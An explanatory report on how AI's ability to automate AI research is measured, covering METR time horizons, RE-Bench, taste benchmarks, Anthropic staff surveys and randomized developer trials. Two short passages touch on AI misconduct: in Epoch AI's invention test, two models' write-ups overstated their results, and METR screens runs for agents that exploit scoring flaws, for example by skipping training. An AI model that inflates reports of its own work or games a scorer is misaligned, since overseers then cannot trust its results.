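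A single check at the end of a chain saves work only if a person can tell from the final output whether the earlier steps went well, which is often difficult in AI research. For example, a model accidentally trained on its test questions gets a good score that looks just like a real improvement. Researchers who suspect such errors have to check the intermediate steps too, which removes much of the benefit of a chain.

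### Tasks that appear and disappear

A fixed list can also go out of date as AI changes the work. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) explains that economists distinguish between automating existing tasks and creating new ones. New tasks can raise demand for human labor even as machines take over old ones.

Anthropic's staff have already taken on such tasks. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that human attention had come to limit how much AI agents could produce. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Instead, staff build tools that show what the agents are doing and monitor their work, which Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work".

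In the ten-task project, researchers would spend some of the 40 saved hours supervising agents, but a task list written before they had agents would still show 80% of tasks automated. Adding supervision to the list would lower the share to eight in eleven, but readers could learn little from one extra entry about how much time supervision takes.

Other tasks may become unnecessary. Epoch AI gives the example of writing a memo that summarizes the main findings, which AI systems might not need if they have other ways to share information. AI could keep scoring low on that task without slowing research. Nobody knows which of the sixty-odd tasks AI would have to master before progress became self-reinforcing, so even accurate ratings for all of them would not be enough to predict when that would happen.

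AI systems might also make progress in ways that don't resemble human research. A human team runs a limited number of experiments partly because people have to prepare and interpret each one. With enough computing power, a large group of agents might try many more variations and spend less effort choosing between them. The researchers who compiled the list acknowledge that a list of human tasks would not cover this kind of progress, and that they would have to revise theirs.

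They present the list as a first attempt and as a supplement to other evidence. Their main argument for it is that forecasters tend to extrapolate whatever is easiest to measure, such as computing power or scores on tests with clear answers. Fine-tuning a small language model makes a convenient test, but research at a large company may also require work that is harder to test, such as coordinating five projects at once in a million lines of code, without a clear criterion for success. With a list, forecasters can see which tasks a rising test score covers and which it leaves out. They can also ask researchers how much AI helps with each task, or sort records of AI use by task, including tasks that have no test.

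## Testing AI systems on research tasks

The ratings in a task list are opinions, whether they come from researchers or from an AI judge. An evaluator can check them by giving AI systems and skilled people the same research task and scoring the results the same way.

### RE-Bench and similar tests

In November 2024, METR published RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning engineering tasks. One task starts with a script that fine-tunes a language model, which means training an existing model a little further. Participants must make the script run as fast as possible without changing what it does. Other tasks include repairing a damaged model and using small experiments to predict the best settings for a large training run. People and AI agents get the same instructions and the same computer, with up to six H100 GPUs. In most tasks, they can check their score at any time.

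METR puts all results on a common scale, where the starting code scores 0 and a strong solution prepared in advance scores 1. The fine-tuning script takes about 4.5 minutes to run in its starting version and about 1.6 minutes in the strong solution. The score depends on the logarithm of the time, so each halving counts equally, and a script that runs in 2.7 minutes scores about 0.5. A participant who beats the strong solution scores above 1.

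METR had 61 experts make 71 eight-hour attempts at the tasks. The experts improved on the starting code in 82% of attempts and matched or beat the strong solution in 24%. The best AI agents of 2024 scored about four times as high as the experts when each had two hours. The experts were slightly ahead with eight hours, and they scored twice as high as the agents with 32 hours spread over several attempts. The agents wrote and tested solutions quickly, but people gained more from extra time.

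Those scores are now out of date. Claude Mythos Preview has since far exceeded what skilled people achieve in a working day on the similar test of speeding up training code. Evaluators have also begun to use such tasks to compare how people perform with different AI assistants. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants worked about 1.8 times as fast with a newer model as with an older one.

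OpenAI's MLE-bench (2024) consists of 75 past contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive models. The old leaderboards show how well people did, so OpenAI could compare AI agents with humans without paying anyone to take the test. The best agent it tested at the time earned at least a bronze medal in 16.9% of the contests, and by early 2026 the best entries did so in more than 60%. However, many contestants have described their winning solutions online, and those descriptions may have been in a model's training data.

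PaperBench (2025) tests whether agents can reproduce the results of 20 machine learning papers without seeing the original code. OpenAI worked with the papers' authors to break the work into 8,316 small requirements, and an AI judge checks which ones an agent has met. The best agent in the first round scored 21%. On three of the papers, researchers who had or were pursuing a machine learning PhD scored 41% after 48 hours of work, compared with 27% for OpenAI's o1 model. By July 2026, agents could do all the engineering for two unpublished research projects.

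### How METR calculates a time horizon

A medal rate and a share of requirements met use different units, so they cannot be compared directly. METR's time horizon avoids this problem by measuring a task's difficulty as the time a skilled human needs to complete it. An AI system's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds at a stated rate, such as 50%.

METR first measures how long people take to complete each task. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. It uses estimates for tasks without reliable timings. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and come from RE-Bench, a larger collection called HCAST, and a set of short software problems.

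An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, which gives the probability of success for each human time. The curve can be written as

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For GPT-5, released in 2025, the 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes and the 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to figures that tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, collected from METR's report. Those two points give a β of about 0.81, from which the rest of the curve follows.

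| Time a person needs | GPT-5's predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 89% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

The 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% horizon because success rates fall gradually as tasks get longer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), which introduced the method, found that the 50% horizon was about five times as long as the 80% horizon across models. On the GPT-5 curve, a 99% success rate would correspond to tasks of about half a minute. METR does not report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could change the result.

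A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. When agents succeed, they are usually several times faster than people. An agent's chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each one. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

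The human times are for people who are new to the project. An engineer who already knows the code would often be faster, so METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. For example, someone on the SmolLM3 team who had built the training code would need less time to set up the attention experiment than an equally skilled outsider, and the horizon is based on the outsider's time.

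### The figures and their margins of error

*Automating AI Research* (2026), an issue of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI, lists the leading models' 50% horizons up to spring 2026. For November, Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) cites The Information's report on METR's latest update.

| Date | Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds |
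| 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| 2024 | o1 | 40 minutes |
| 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 6 hours |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | About a work week |

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Faisal gives a recent doubling time of 3.6 months.

Individual figures are much less certain than the table suggests. Cotra (2026) points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is this wide because METR's task collection was saturated. The model could do most of the tasks, and a task can show which model is better only if some models fail it. METR (2026) had enlarged the collection in January 2026 from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number of long ones from 14 to 31, but by May it was warning that measurements above 16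 hours were unreliable.

Small samples make the figures sensitive to a few results. *How to game the METR plot* points out that an earlier version had only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for the leading models, so one or two extra successes could noticeably lengthen a model's horizon. Many of those tasks involved cybersecurity or training models, which AI companies deliberately train their systems to do. A company's model may therefore improve faster on these kinds of tasks than on the rest of research, even if the company hasn't seen the test tasks.

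Horizon estimates also depend on the shape of the curve. METR (2026) found that its formula gives a lot of weight to failures on very easy tasks. These failures make the curve shallower, which lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80% one. Other reasonable curves would lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise 80% horizons by up to 100%. The choice of tasks often adds a further uncertainty of a factor of two in either direction.

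Human time may not be a good measure of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Difficulty therefore increased much less from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases in time. Some of the apparent progress between GPT-4 and o1 falls within the 2-to-30-minute range, but the later rise in time horizons from 40 minutes to 12 hours is above it.

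### Why measurement is getting harder

For METR's November 20 update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026) added two kinds of tasks to the collection, each with its own problem: tasks that would take people far longer, and more open-ended tasks.

Timing people on long tasks is expensive. Two human attempts at each of 50 tasks lasting 32 hours would take 3,200 hours. METR paid its RE-Bench experts about $1,855 per eight-hour attempt, so at the same rate the attempts would cost about $740,000, not counting computing power. Some attempts would also fail and produce no time. An evaluator can estimate the times instead, as METR did for its new long tasks, but then the horizon depends partly on guesses.

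Estimated human times affect the results. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's earlier figures to include the uncertainty in the human times. Accounting for people's failed attempts lengthened the time horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would lengthen or shorten them by a factor of 2.3.

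Open-ended tasks are hard to score. A program can measure how fast a script runs, but not whether a new research direction is promising. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, which is METR's own line of work, and had its researchers grade the designs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, METR's staff found none of them useful. But they rated the work of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

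A handful of grades like these can show that models have improved but not how fast. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Graders are expensive and disagree with each other, and "above the bar" has no natural unit, as time does with hours.

Ordinary work at AI companies differs from the tests in other ways. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's list of differences: the tasks involve no other agents, they rarely limit resources such as computing power, and few penalize a single mistake. Someone managing a large training run faces all three difficulties at once. METR has also found that agents do much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it. Code can pass every automatic check and still be too poorly documented or hard to maintain for a colleague to use.

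Companies' internal data suggest that the difference is large. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks on their own, while METR's update gives GPT-6 Astra a 50% horizon of about a week. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at 80% success and finds that METR's trend implies horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are unreliable because Naam inferred METR's horizons from a general index of AI capabilities rather than from test runs, and because companies may choose or time their tasks differently from METR. Still, the choice of curve alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

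### Giving agents an open research question

Some evaluators have tested research more directly by asking agents to find something new. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI describes an experiment that required agents to invent a training method. A human team had recently found one that worked well, and two of the models had been trained too early for their training data to include it. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 2%.

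The measure resembles RE-Bench's scale, with the ordinary method at 0 and the human-invented method at 1. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.15 and Fable 5 scored 0.02. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. A company that relied on such reports would have overestimated its agents, and would have had to repeat the experiments to discover the error.

Epoch AI also tested two newer models whose training data included the human method. They did better but did not fully solve the task. Because of this contamination, their results don't measure how well they can invent methods. The same problem affects any test based on a real discovery. Once the discovery is published, later models are trained on it, and evaluators have to find a new one.

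Testing agents on unpublished research avoids the problem. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power to answer each paper's central question. They did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' original authors judged the results and rejected both.

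AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post about the same study, gives some of the reasons. The agents gave up on ambitious targets within a day and ignored some of their instructions. Neither failing would matter much in RE-Bench, where an agent can check its score at any time to see whether it is getting closer to the goal. In this study, the agents had to decide for themselves whether a disappointing first result meant the idea was wrong or needed more work.

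Two papers are a very small sample. Agents that could satisfy the original authors on one question in three would still fail on both about 44% of the time. The study therefore shows that agents can't reliably do research of this kind, but they may sometimes succeed. Kirgis and colleagues consider anonymous peer review overstretched and partly random, so they chose the original authors as judges instead. The original authors know the question better than any outside reviewer would, but they may favor their own way of answering it.

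### Judging which ideas will work

Researchers often call the ability to choose worthwhile ideas "taste". *TastyBench*, which proposes a way to test it, notes that few tests measure taste, while many measure engineering skill. Two tests of taste have given very different results.

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an AI system can tell which of two research ideas with the same purpose did better in experiments. The ideas and results came from conference papers published after the underlying model was trained. The system, a version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and connected to a paper search tool, chose correctly in 77% of 1,585 pairs. On ideas about language processing, it was right 64% of the time, compared with 49% for human experts. OpenAI's o3, which had no such training, did no better than chance.

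*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models agree with experienced researchers about which proposals for AI safety research are better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Four researchers scored the proposals for each question, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The test used only the 92 pairs where a researcher felt strongly confident and gave the two proposals scores at least two points apart, out of five. Another researcher would agree with the preferred choice an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and most models were close to the 50% expected from guessing.

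With 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so even Fable 5's result is only marginally better than chance. A margin of 2 points, similar to Wen and colleagues', would require about 25 times as many pairs. Sarah Wang reran the test in November and reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* that two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. The results show no sign that models' judgment improves along with their coding, but a test this small could easily miss a modest improvement.

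The two tests also define a correct answer differently. Wen and colleagues used the outcomes of experiments, while TASTE uses the opinions of experts. The experts in their 2025 study predicted outcomes no better than chance, so a model's rating of a proposal may be right even if researchers disagree with it. But TASTE covers questions that a quick experiment can't settle, such as whether a line of work will reduce the risks from future AI systems, and expert opinion may be the best available standard for those. Wen and colleagues also trained their system on thousands of past results, while the models in TASTE had no special training for the task. Companies with records of their own failed experiments could train a model on them in the same way.

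Models may do better with smaller decisions. According to the blog post *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*, Anthropic used real research sessions to compare the next step a model proposed with the one the human researcher had taken. Claude Opus 4.7's step was judged better in 50% of cases, and Claude Mythos's in 60%. Mid-session, a model can see the latest results and needs to look only one step ahead, while someone choosing between two research proposals has no results yet and has to imagine months of work.

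### Passes, failures and newer models

When an agent makes a training script run three times as fast, evaluators mainly have to rule out that it had seen the solution before or had exploited a flaw in the scoring, for instance by skipping part of the training. METR uses software to search for such cases and has several people review any suspicious runs. A genuine pass shows that the agent can do the task, but not that it would succeed every time or could have chosen the goal itself.

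Failures are harder to interpret because they can have causes other than lack of ability. The task may be faulty, the budget may be too small, or the model may be poorly suited to its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and manages its work. METR therefore tries out scaffolds on a separate set of tasks before the real test. A failure after six days and thousands of dollars is better evidence of a weakness than a failure after one cheap attempt, but it is still evidence only about the model tested.

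The tested model is often no longer the latest by the time the results appear. METR needs at least one to two weeks for a time horizon evaluation, and in May its page listed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models it had not measured. Both companies whose models failed Epoch AI's invention test have since released newer ones. A published failure can therefore be out of date by the time people read it, though a pass usually still holds for later models.

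### Test results as an early warning

Despite these weaknesses, rapid improvement on tests may give early warning of faster AI research. Evaluators can test a model at or before its release, but its effect on the pace of research shows up only after researchers have used it for months. An agent also has to be able to run experiments before it can speed up research by doing so.

Trends are also more reliable than individual horizons. If METR's human times were all twice as long as they should be, every horizon would be twice as long too, but the doubling time would be the same. In ErnestScribbler's recalculations, the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. However, an error that grows with task length would distort the trend. ErnestScribbler could not rule out, for example, that METR had used stronger people for harder tasks, which would cause such an error.

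Recent results give some support to those who took the trend seriously. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the leading horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40. Within weeks, the estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, and Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative. The November figure of about a work week is close to the upper end of that forecast. METR has also found similar exponential trends in fields other than software, though with horizons of very different lengths.

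How much warning the tests give depends on whether AI's performance on real research lags its test performance by a steady amount. If horizons on companies' own tasks stayed 33 times shorter than METR's trend implies, performance on real work would be about five doublings behind, or 18 months at the recent pace. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend predicts. In that case, scores on well-defined tasks could keep rising quickly while research speeds up only slowly.

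## Asking AI company staff how much faster they work

AI companies can also ask their own researchers how much AI helps them. A survey is cheap and covers the researchers' everyday work instead of tasks an evaluator has chosen. It can also include models nobody outside the company has used. But respondents have to compare their recent work with an imagined period without AI, which is hard to do. Most of what outsiders know about such surveys comes from Anthropic.

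### Could the model replace a junior researcher?

Until early 2026, Anthropic's safety policy contained a threshold for AI that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. If a model crossed it, the company had to identify the main risks from models pursuing goals their developers did not intend, and explain how it had reduced those risks. Anthropic used staff surveys to help decide whether a new model had crossed the threshold.

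The system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, reports a survey of 18 Anthropic technical staff. Most were among the company's 30 heaviest users of Claude Code. They spent more than two hours trying the model on their own research, took notes, and estimated how much it raised their productivity. Anthropic also asked them whether the model could completely automate a junior machine learning researcher.

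The company decided in advance to treat the model as below the threshold if fewer than half of the participants said yes and the median productivity estimate was under 3x, though it would also consider their comments. This rule was lenient, since the model could still have counted as below the threshold if eight of the 18 participants had said yes. Nobody thought the model had crossed the threshold, but two people called it a near-complete replacement for an entry-level researcher, with important caveats.

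The survey for Claude Opus 4.6, in early 2026, mattered more because the model had done so well on most of Anthropic's automated tests that Anthropic could no longer use them to show it was below the threshold. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on the opinions of 16 staff, this time deliberately including people from general research and from infrastructure and maintenance, not just heavy users. It asked them whether better scaffolding and tools could turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job.

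Anthropic then contacted the five who had given the higher answers. Several had said other things that seemed to contradict those answers, such as that the model probably couldn't handle a week-long task even with human help. According to Anthropic, all five either had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. It reported the result as 0 of 16. It also said its case that the model hadn't crossed the threshold was weaker than for any earlier model, and that it expected models to cross it in the near future.

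### METR's review of the survey

Anthropic used this result in its February 2026 risk report to argue that catastrophe from automated research was very unlikely. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the survey provides little evidence about the level of risk.

One reason is that the answer options for the most important question were too coarse. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who saw a 45% chance that the model could replace a junior researcher had to choose the same answer as someone who thought it impossible. Even if all staff chose this option, the risk could still be substantial.

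The small sample adds to the uncertainty. Even if Anthropic had drawn 16 people at random and all had said no, as many as one in six of its staff might have said yes. METR also doubted that people who have not spent much time with a model can judge what it could do with better tools.

The survey's wording may have encouraged low answers. Its title mentioned ASL-4, the stricter level of safeguards that the result could trigger, and staff read in the introduction that Anthropic would use their answers to rule that level in or out. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered the wording and the follow-up conversations minor problems. People may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. Anthropic also contacted only those whose answers implied higher risk, so nobody would have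 found out if any of the other eleven had misunderstood the question. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

One of the five people never answered the question directly, even after the follow-up. Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no, and told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different." METR classified this as a significant issue in its original review. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one did not directly answer.

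METR sent Anthropic two versions of the review on April 27, 2026. The second omits two objections because METR expected Anthropic to correct the risk report. The corrections were to make the missing answer clear and to add "modest" to the description of the scaffolding improvements, because staff had seen that word in the survey but readers of the report had not.

METR still agreed that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of this kind, based on its own tests and on months of use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. With only the evidence in the original risk report, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. It also thought the company had asked too narrow a question. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analyzed the results while people chose the direction, progress could speed up enormously without AI having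 replaced every part of a researcher's job.

METR recommended that future surveys include more participants, use neutral wording, and either offer an answer such as "below 1%" or let participants enter any percentage. It also asked Anthropic to report how long participants had used the model and what kind of access they had.

### Reported gains of 2 to 12 times

Anthropic's staff have also estimated how much more productive AI makes them. A gain of 100% means twice the output.

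| Time | Model | Respondents | Reported productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 18, mostly heavy users of Claude Code | Median 2 times, mean 3.2 |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 in a wider range of roles | Median 2 times, mean 2.5 |
| March 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 130, in a poll on the workplace chat service Slack | Median 4 times |
| November 2026 | Internal models | Not published | About 12 times |

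The median stayed at 2 between the first two surveys, but Anthropic had replaced a group of enthusiasts with a broader one, which could have hidden an improvement from Opus 4.6 over its predecessor. The means are even less reliable than the medians in groups this small. Individual estimates for Opus 4.6 ranged from a gain of 30% to 700%. If all 16 people gave an estimate and only one gave the top answer, that answer raised the mean gain from about 115% to 152%.

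The 4-fold figure for Mythos Preview comes from a much larger group, but Anthropic did not publish the question or say how long people spent answering it. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) presents the last figure as an informal self-report from Anthropic staff, without giving the question, the sample size or a range.

### What "4 times as productive" could mean

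In the April 2026 note for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt objected that nobody outside Anthropic could tell what the Mythos figure measured. It could be a serial labor uplift, with everyone in effect working four times as fast at everything, or only a speedup on the work people now do with AI. Greenblatt also found it unclear how strongly the company endorsed the number. Anthropic had written that it took the result seriously and that the number matched its own experience of the model.

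An example from METR shows how easily respondents could mean different things by "productivity". A researcher spends four hours of the day coding with Claude, four times as fast as by hand, and four hours in meetings, where AI doesn't help. The coding would have taken 16 hours without AI, so the day's work would have taken 20 hours instead of 8, or 2.5 times as long. If the value of the work follows the square-root rule from the example of ten researchers, it has only doubled. The researcher could truthfully answer 4, 2.5 or 2 to a question about productivity.

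Greenblatt tentatively guessed that serial uplift was about 1.55, or about 1.75 for research engineering alone, and thought that well-informed Anthropic employees would also put it closer to 1.5 than to 4. A true figure of 4 would have cut Greenblatt's expected time until AI can take over coding from four years to about 1.3.

Another statement in the Mythos system card suggests that the 4x gain staff reported was not a serial uplift. Anthropic estimated that AI would double its overall pace of progress only if the productivity gain were roughly 40-fold, about ten times what staff reported. Greenblatt estimated that a serial uplift of about 5x would be enough. Either Anthropic's model of how research works was very different from Greenblatt's, or its staff were reporting something other than serial uplift.

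Later estimates are higher. In July, Kwa put the uplift from coding agents alone at about 2.5, based on the company's code output. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Cotra calculated from this that AI must have made research staff about 4 to 9 times as productive when the faster pace began, and perhaps 10 times by November. Cotra considers this a surprisingly good match for the informal 12-fold figure from staff.

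The agreement is weaker than it looks because METR's estimate is imprecise. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks. If faster staff accounted for all of the acceleration, that range would imply a serial uplift of 1.3 to 12 under Greenblatt's constants. The estimate therefore can't confirm a 12-fold gain or rule out one close to Greenblatt's figure.

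The later estimates also cover better models, so they don't prove that Greenblatt was wrong in April. But METR found the faster pace over the whole year from October 2025 to October 2026, which includes April, when an uplift of 1.55 would have made progress only about 18% faster. Either the uplift was already higher by then, or something besides AI assistance caused much of the early acceleration. METR thinks other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. By the summer, AI's contribution was clearly harder to dismiss. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August edition of that report, found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the early-warning threshold the company was using by then.

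To improve the surveys, Greenblatt proposes that companies publish the question and how long people took to answer it. A company that considers its survey a quick, low-effort exercise should say so. Greenblatt also wants Anthropic to state its official view using a precise definition of uplift, along with the views of named leaders such as co-founder Jared Kaplan. Ideally, an outside organization would run the surveys and use the same method at every company. A reader of the Redwood Research note suggested that Greenblatt or another outsider write the questionnaire, since companies may not know what to ask.

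Greenblatt would rather survey employees who understand the different notions of uplift and follow AI forecasting than a representative sample. This would reduce confusion about the question, though such people may also have stronger opinions about how fast AI is improving. Some difficulty remains even with precise wording, because respondents have to compare two companies that do different work. As another comment on the note pointed out, staff who worked four times as fast without AI would still write less code than staff with AI and would do more of other things.

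### A randomized check

Surveys can't show whether people's estimates are right. METR's trial in early 2025 tested such estimates and found that 16 experienced open-source developers misjudged how AI affected their own speed.

The developers described each task before starting it. METR then decided at random whether they could use AI for it, and the developers recorded how long it took. Without this random choice, they would have used AI mainly on tasks where they expected it to help, and differences between the tasks would have distorted the comparison of times. Each developer did some tasks with AI and some without, so the developers, projects and types of work were similar in both groups.

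Before the trial, people's predictions of how much time AI would save ranged from 24% to 40%, according to *The great developer speed-up, with Joel Becker of METR*, a Complex Systems podcast episode with one of the researchers. Tasks with AI took 19% longer, yet afterward the developers still believed AI had saved them about 20% of their time. The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, so the true effect may have been small, but the error in people's beliefs was much larger.

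For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the developers thought they had needed 80 minutes with AI but had actually needed 119. They thought AI made them 1.25 times as fast when it made them 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If respondents in the Mythos poll overestimated by the same factor, their reported gain of 4 would correspond to a true gain of about 2.7, but there is little reason to expect the error to be the same. Kwa thinks the developers' inexperience with AI contributed to their error, whereas Anthropic's staff use AI all day. The developer study remains the best direct evidence that skilled people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

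### Why the follow-up trial failed

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. METR (2026) reported that AI now shortened tasks by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones. Neither result was clearly different from no effect, as the confidence intervals ran from a 38% saving to a 9% slowdown for the returning developers and from a 15% saving to a 9% slowdown for the new ones.

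METR considers these results unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do about half of their tasks without it. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had not submitted some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting issues that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

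Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours by hand. AI cuts three of them to 1 hour each and the other seven to 9 hours each, which reduces the total from 100 hours to 66, a saving of 34%. If the developer leaves those three tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is only 10%, from 70 hours to 63.

Unfinished tasks can cause the same bias. Some developers were less likely to complete tasks when they were not allowed to use AI, and one completed none of those tasks. If people give up on the tasks that take longest by hand, the measured average time without AI will be too short.

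METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably drove some people away, but it believes people refused mainly because they had come to expect more from AI. These problems affected a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias, but the missing developers probably include those who benefit most from AI.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis of the data, supports this explanation. It estimated a speedup of 6% across all tasks but 12% on those that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The estimate for the developer who gained most was 25%. Developers could apparently tell to some extent which tasks AI would speed up, so the tasks they held back because they expected AI to help probably had larger gains than the ones they submitted.

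The first trial may have had a milder form of the problem. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that they hadn't submitted tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI. Large, open-ended tasks also seemed harder to fit into the study, even where AI might have helped more. The result therefore applies to the tasks developers chose to submit, and AI may have been more useful on the rest of their work. This selection doesn't explain their false beliefs about the tasks they did submit.

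Time savings are also hard to measure when people run several AI agents at once. A developer may start an agent on one task and work on something else until the agent finishes, so it is unclear how much time to count for either task. METR had also assigned tasks one at a time, which may miss part of the benefit of agents. In METR's records of seven of its staff, the person with the largest time savings averaged more than two main agents running at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52.

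METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed up software developers materially, but that this kind of trial can no longer reliably measure by how much. METR has considered running shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay, so that fewer people refuse to work without AI, or giving everyone fixed tasks. It has also considered having each developer use AI for every task or for none, which would prevent people from holding back individual tasks but might lead even more of them to refuse to join. Refusals would be a bigger problem in a trial inside an AI company, because it would have to take AI away from the staff who rely on it most.

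### METR's survey of technical workers

METR then tried to ask better questions in its early 2026 survey of technical workers. Respondents reported larger gains in speed than in value, which METR defined as whatever they, their team or their managers would find valuable.

The survey had its own weaknesses. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, while its own staff and their contacts responded far more often. Those who finished may have been unusually interested in AI. Respondents also had trouble with the questions. METR had worded one question about the fraction of value so that anyone who said the same work would have taken twice as long without AI should have answered "half", but many people's answers did not match.

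METR looked closely at seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It found public results of the work for two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. It suspected the same of two others. A fifth person seemed to have agents doing a lot of productive work, but METR thought this was better described as a gain in speed or quantity than in value.

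METR's own staff gave the lowest value estimates of any group. They knew about the earlier trial and may have corrected for the tendency to overestimate. Alternatively, they may have corrected too much, or AI may help less with their work. METR weakly favors the first explanation.

The median respondent would also give up 29% of a month's salary to keep access to AI tools for that month. This is consistent with a substantial gain, but METR treats it as weak evidence because it had to estimate salaries and the answers varied widely. Employers also receive much of the benefit when staff become more productive, so the amount workers would pay is a poor measure of AI's value.

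For surveys at AI companies, METR recommends asking about value instead of speed. It also recommends asking managers or people who study productivity, who may be less biased about the value of a colleague's work than the colleague is. Managers can see whether projects finish sooner and whether anyone uses the results, although they may know less about which parts AI did.

### When saved time has little value

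Speed overstates value when people use AI for things they would not otherwise have done. The difference can be large. In an example from METR, an academic works 40 hours a week and spends 4 of them using AI to build a small website for a project. Building the site by hand would take 30 times as long, or 120 hours. AI doesn't help with the other 36 hours of work.

The academic can truthfully report that the week's 40 hours of work would have taken 156 hours without AI, 3.9 times as long. But if the website is worth as much as 6 hours of ordinary work, the academic has produced the value of 42 ordinary hours, a gain of only 5%.

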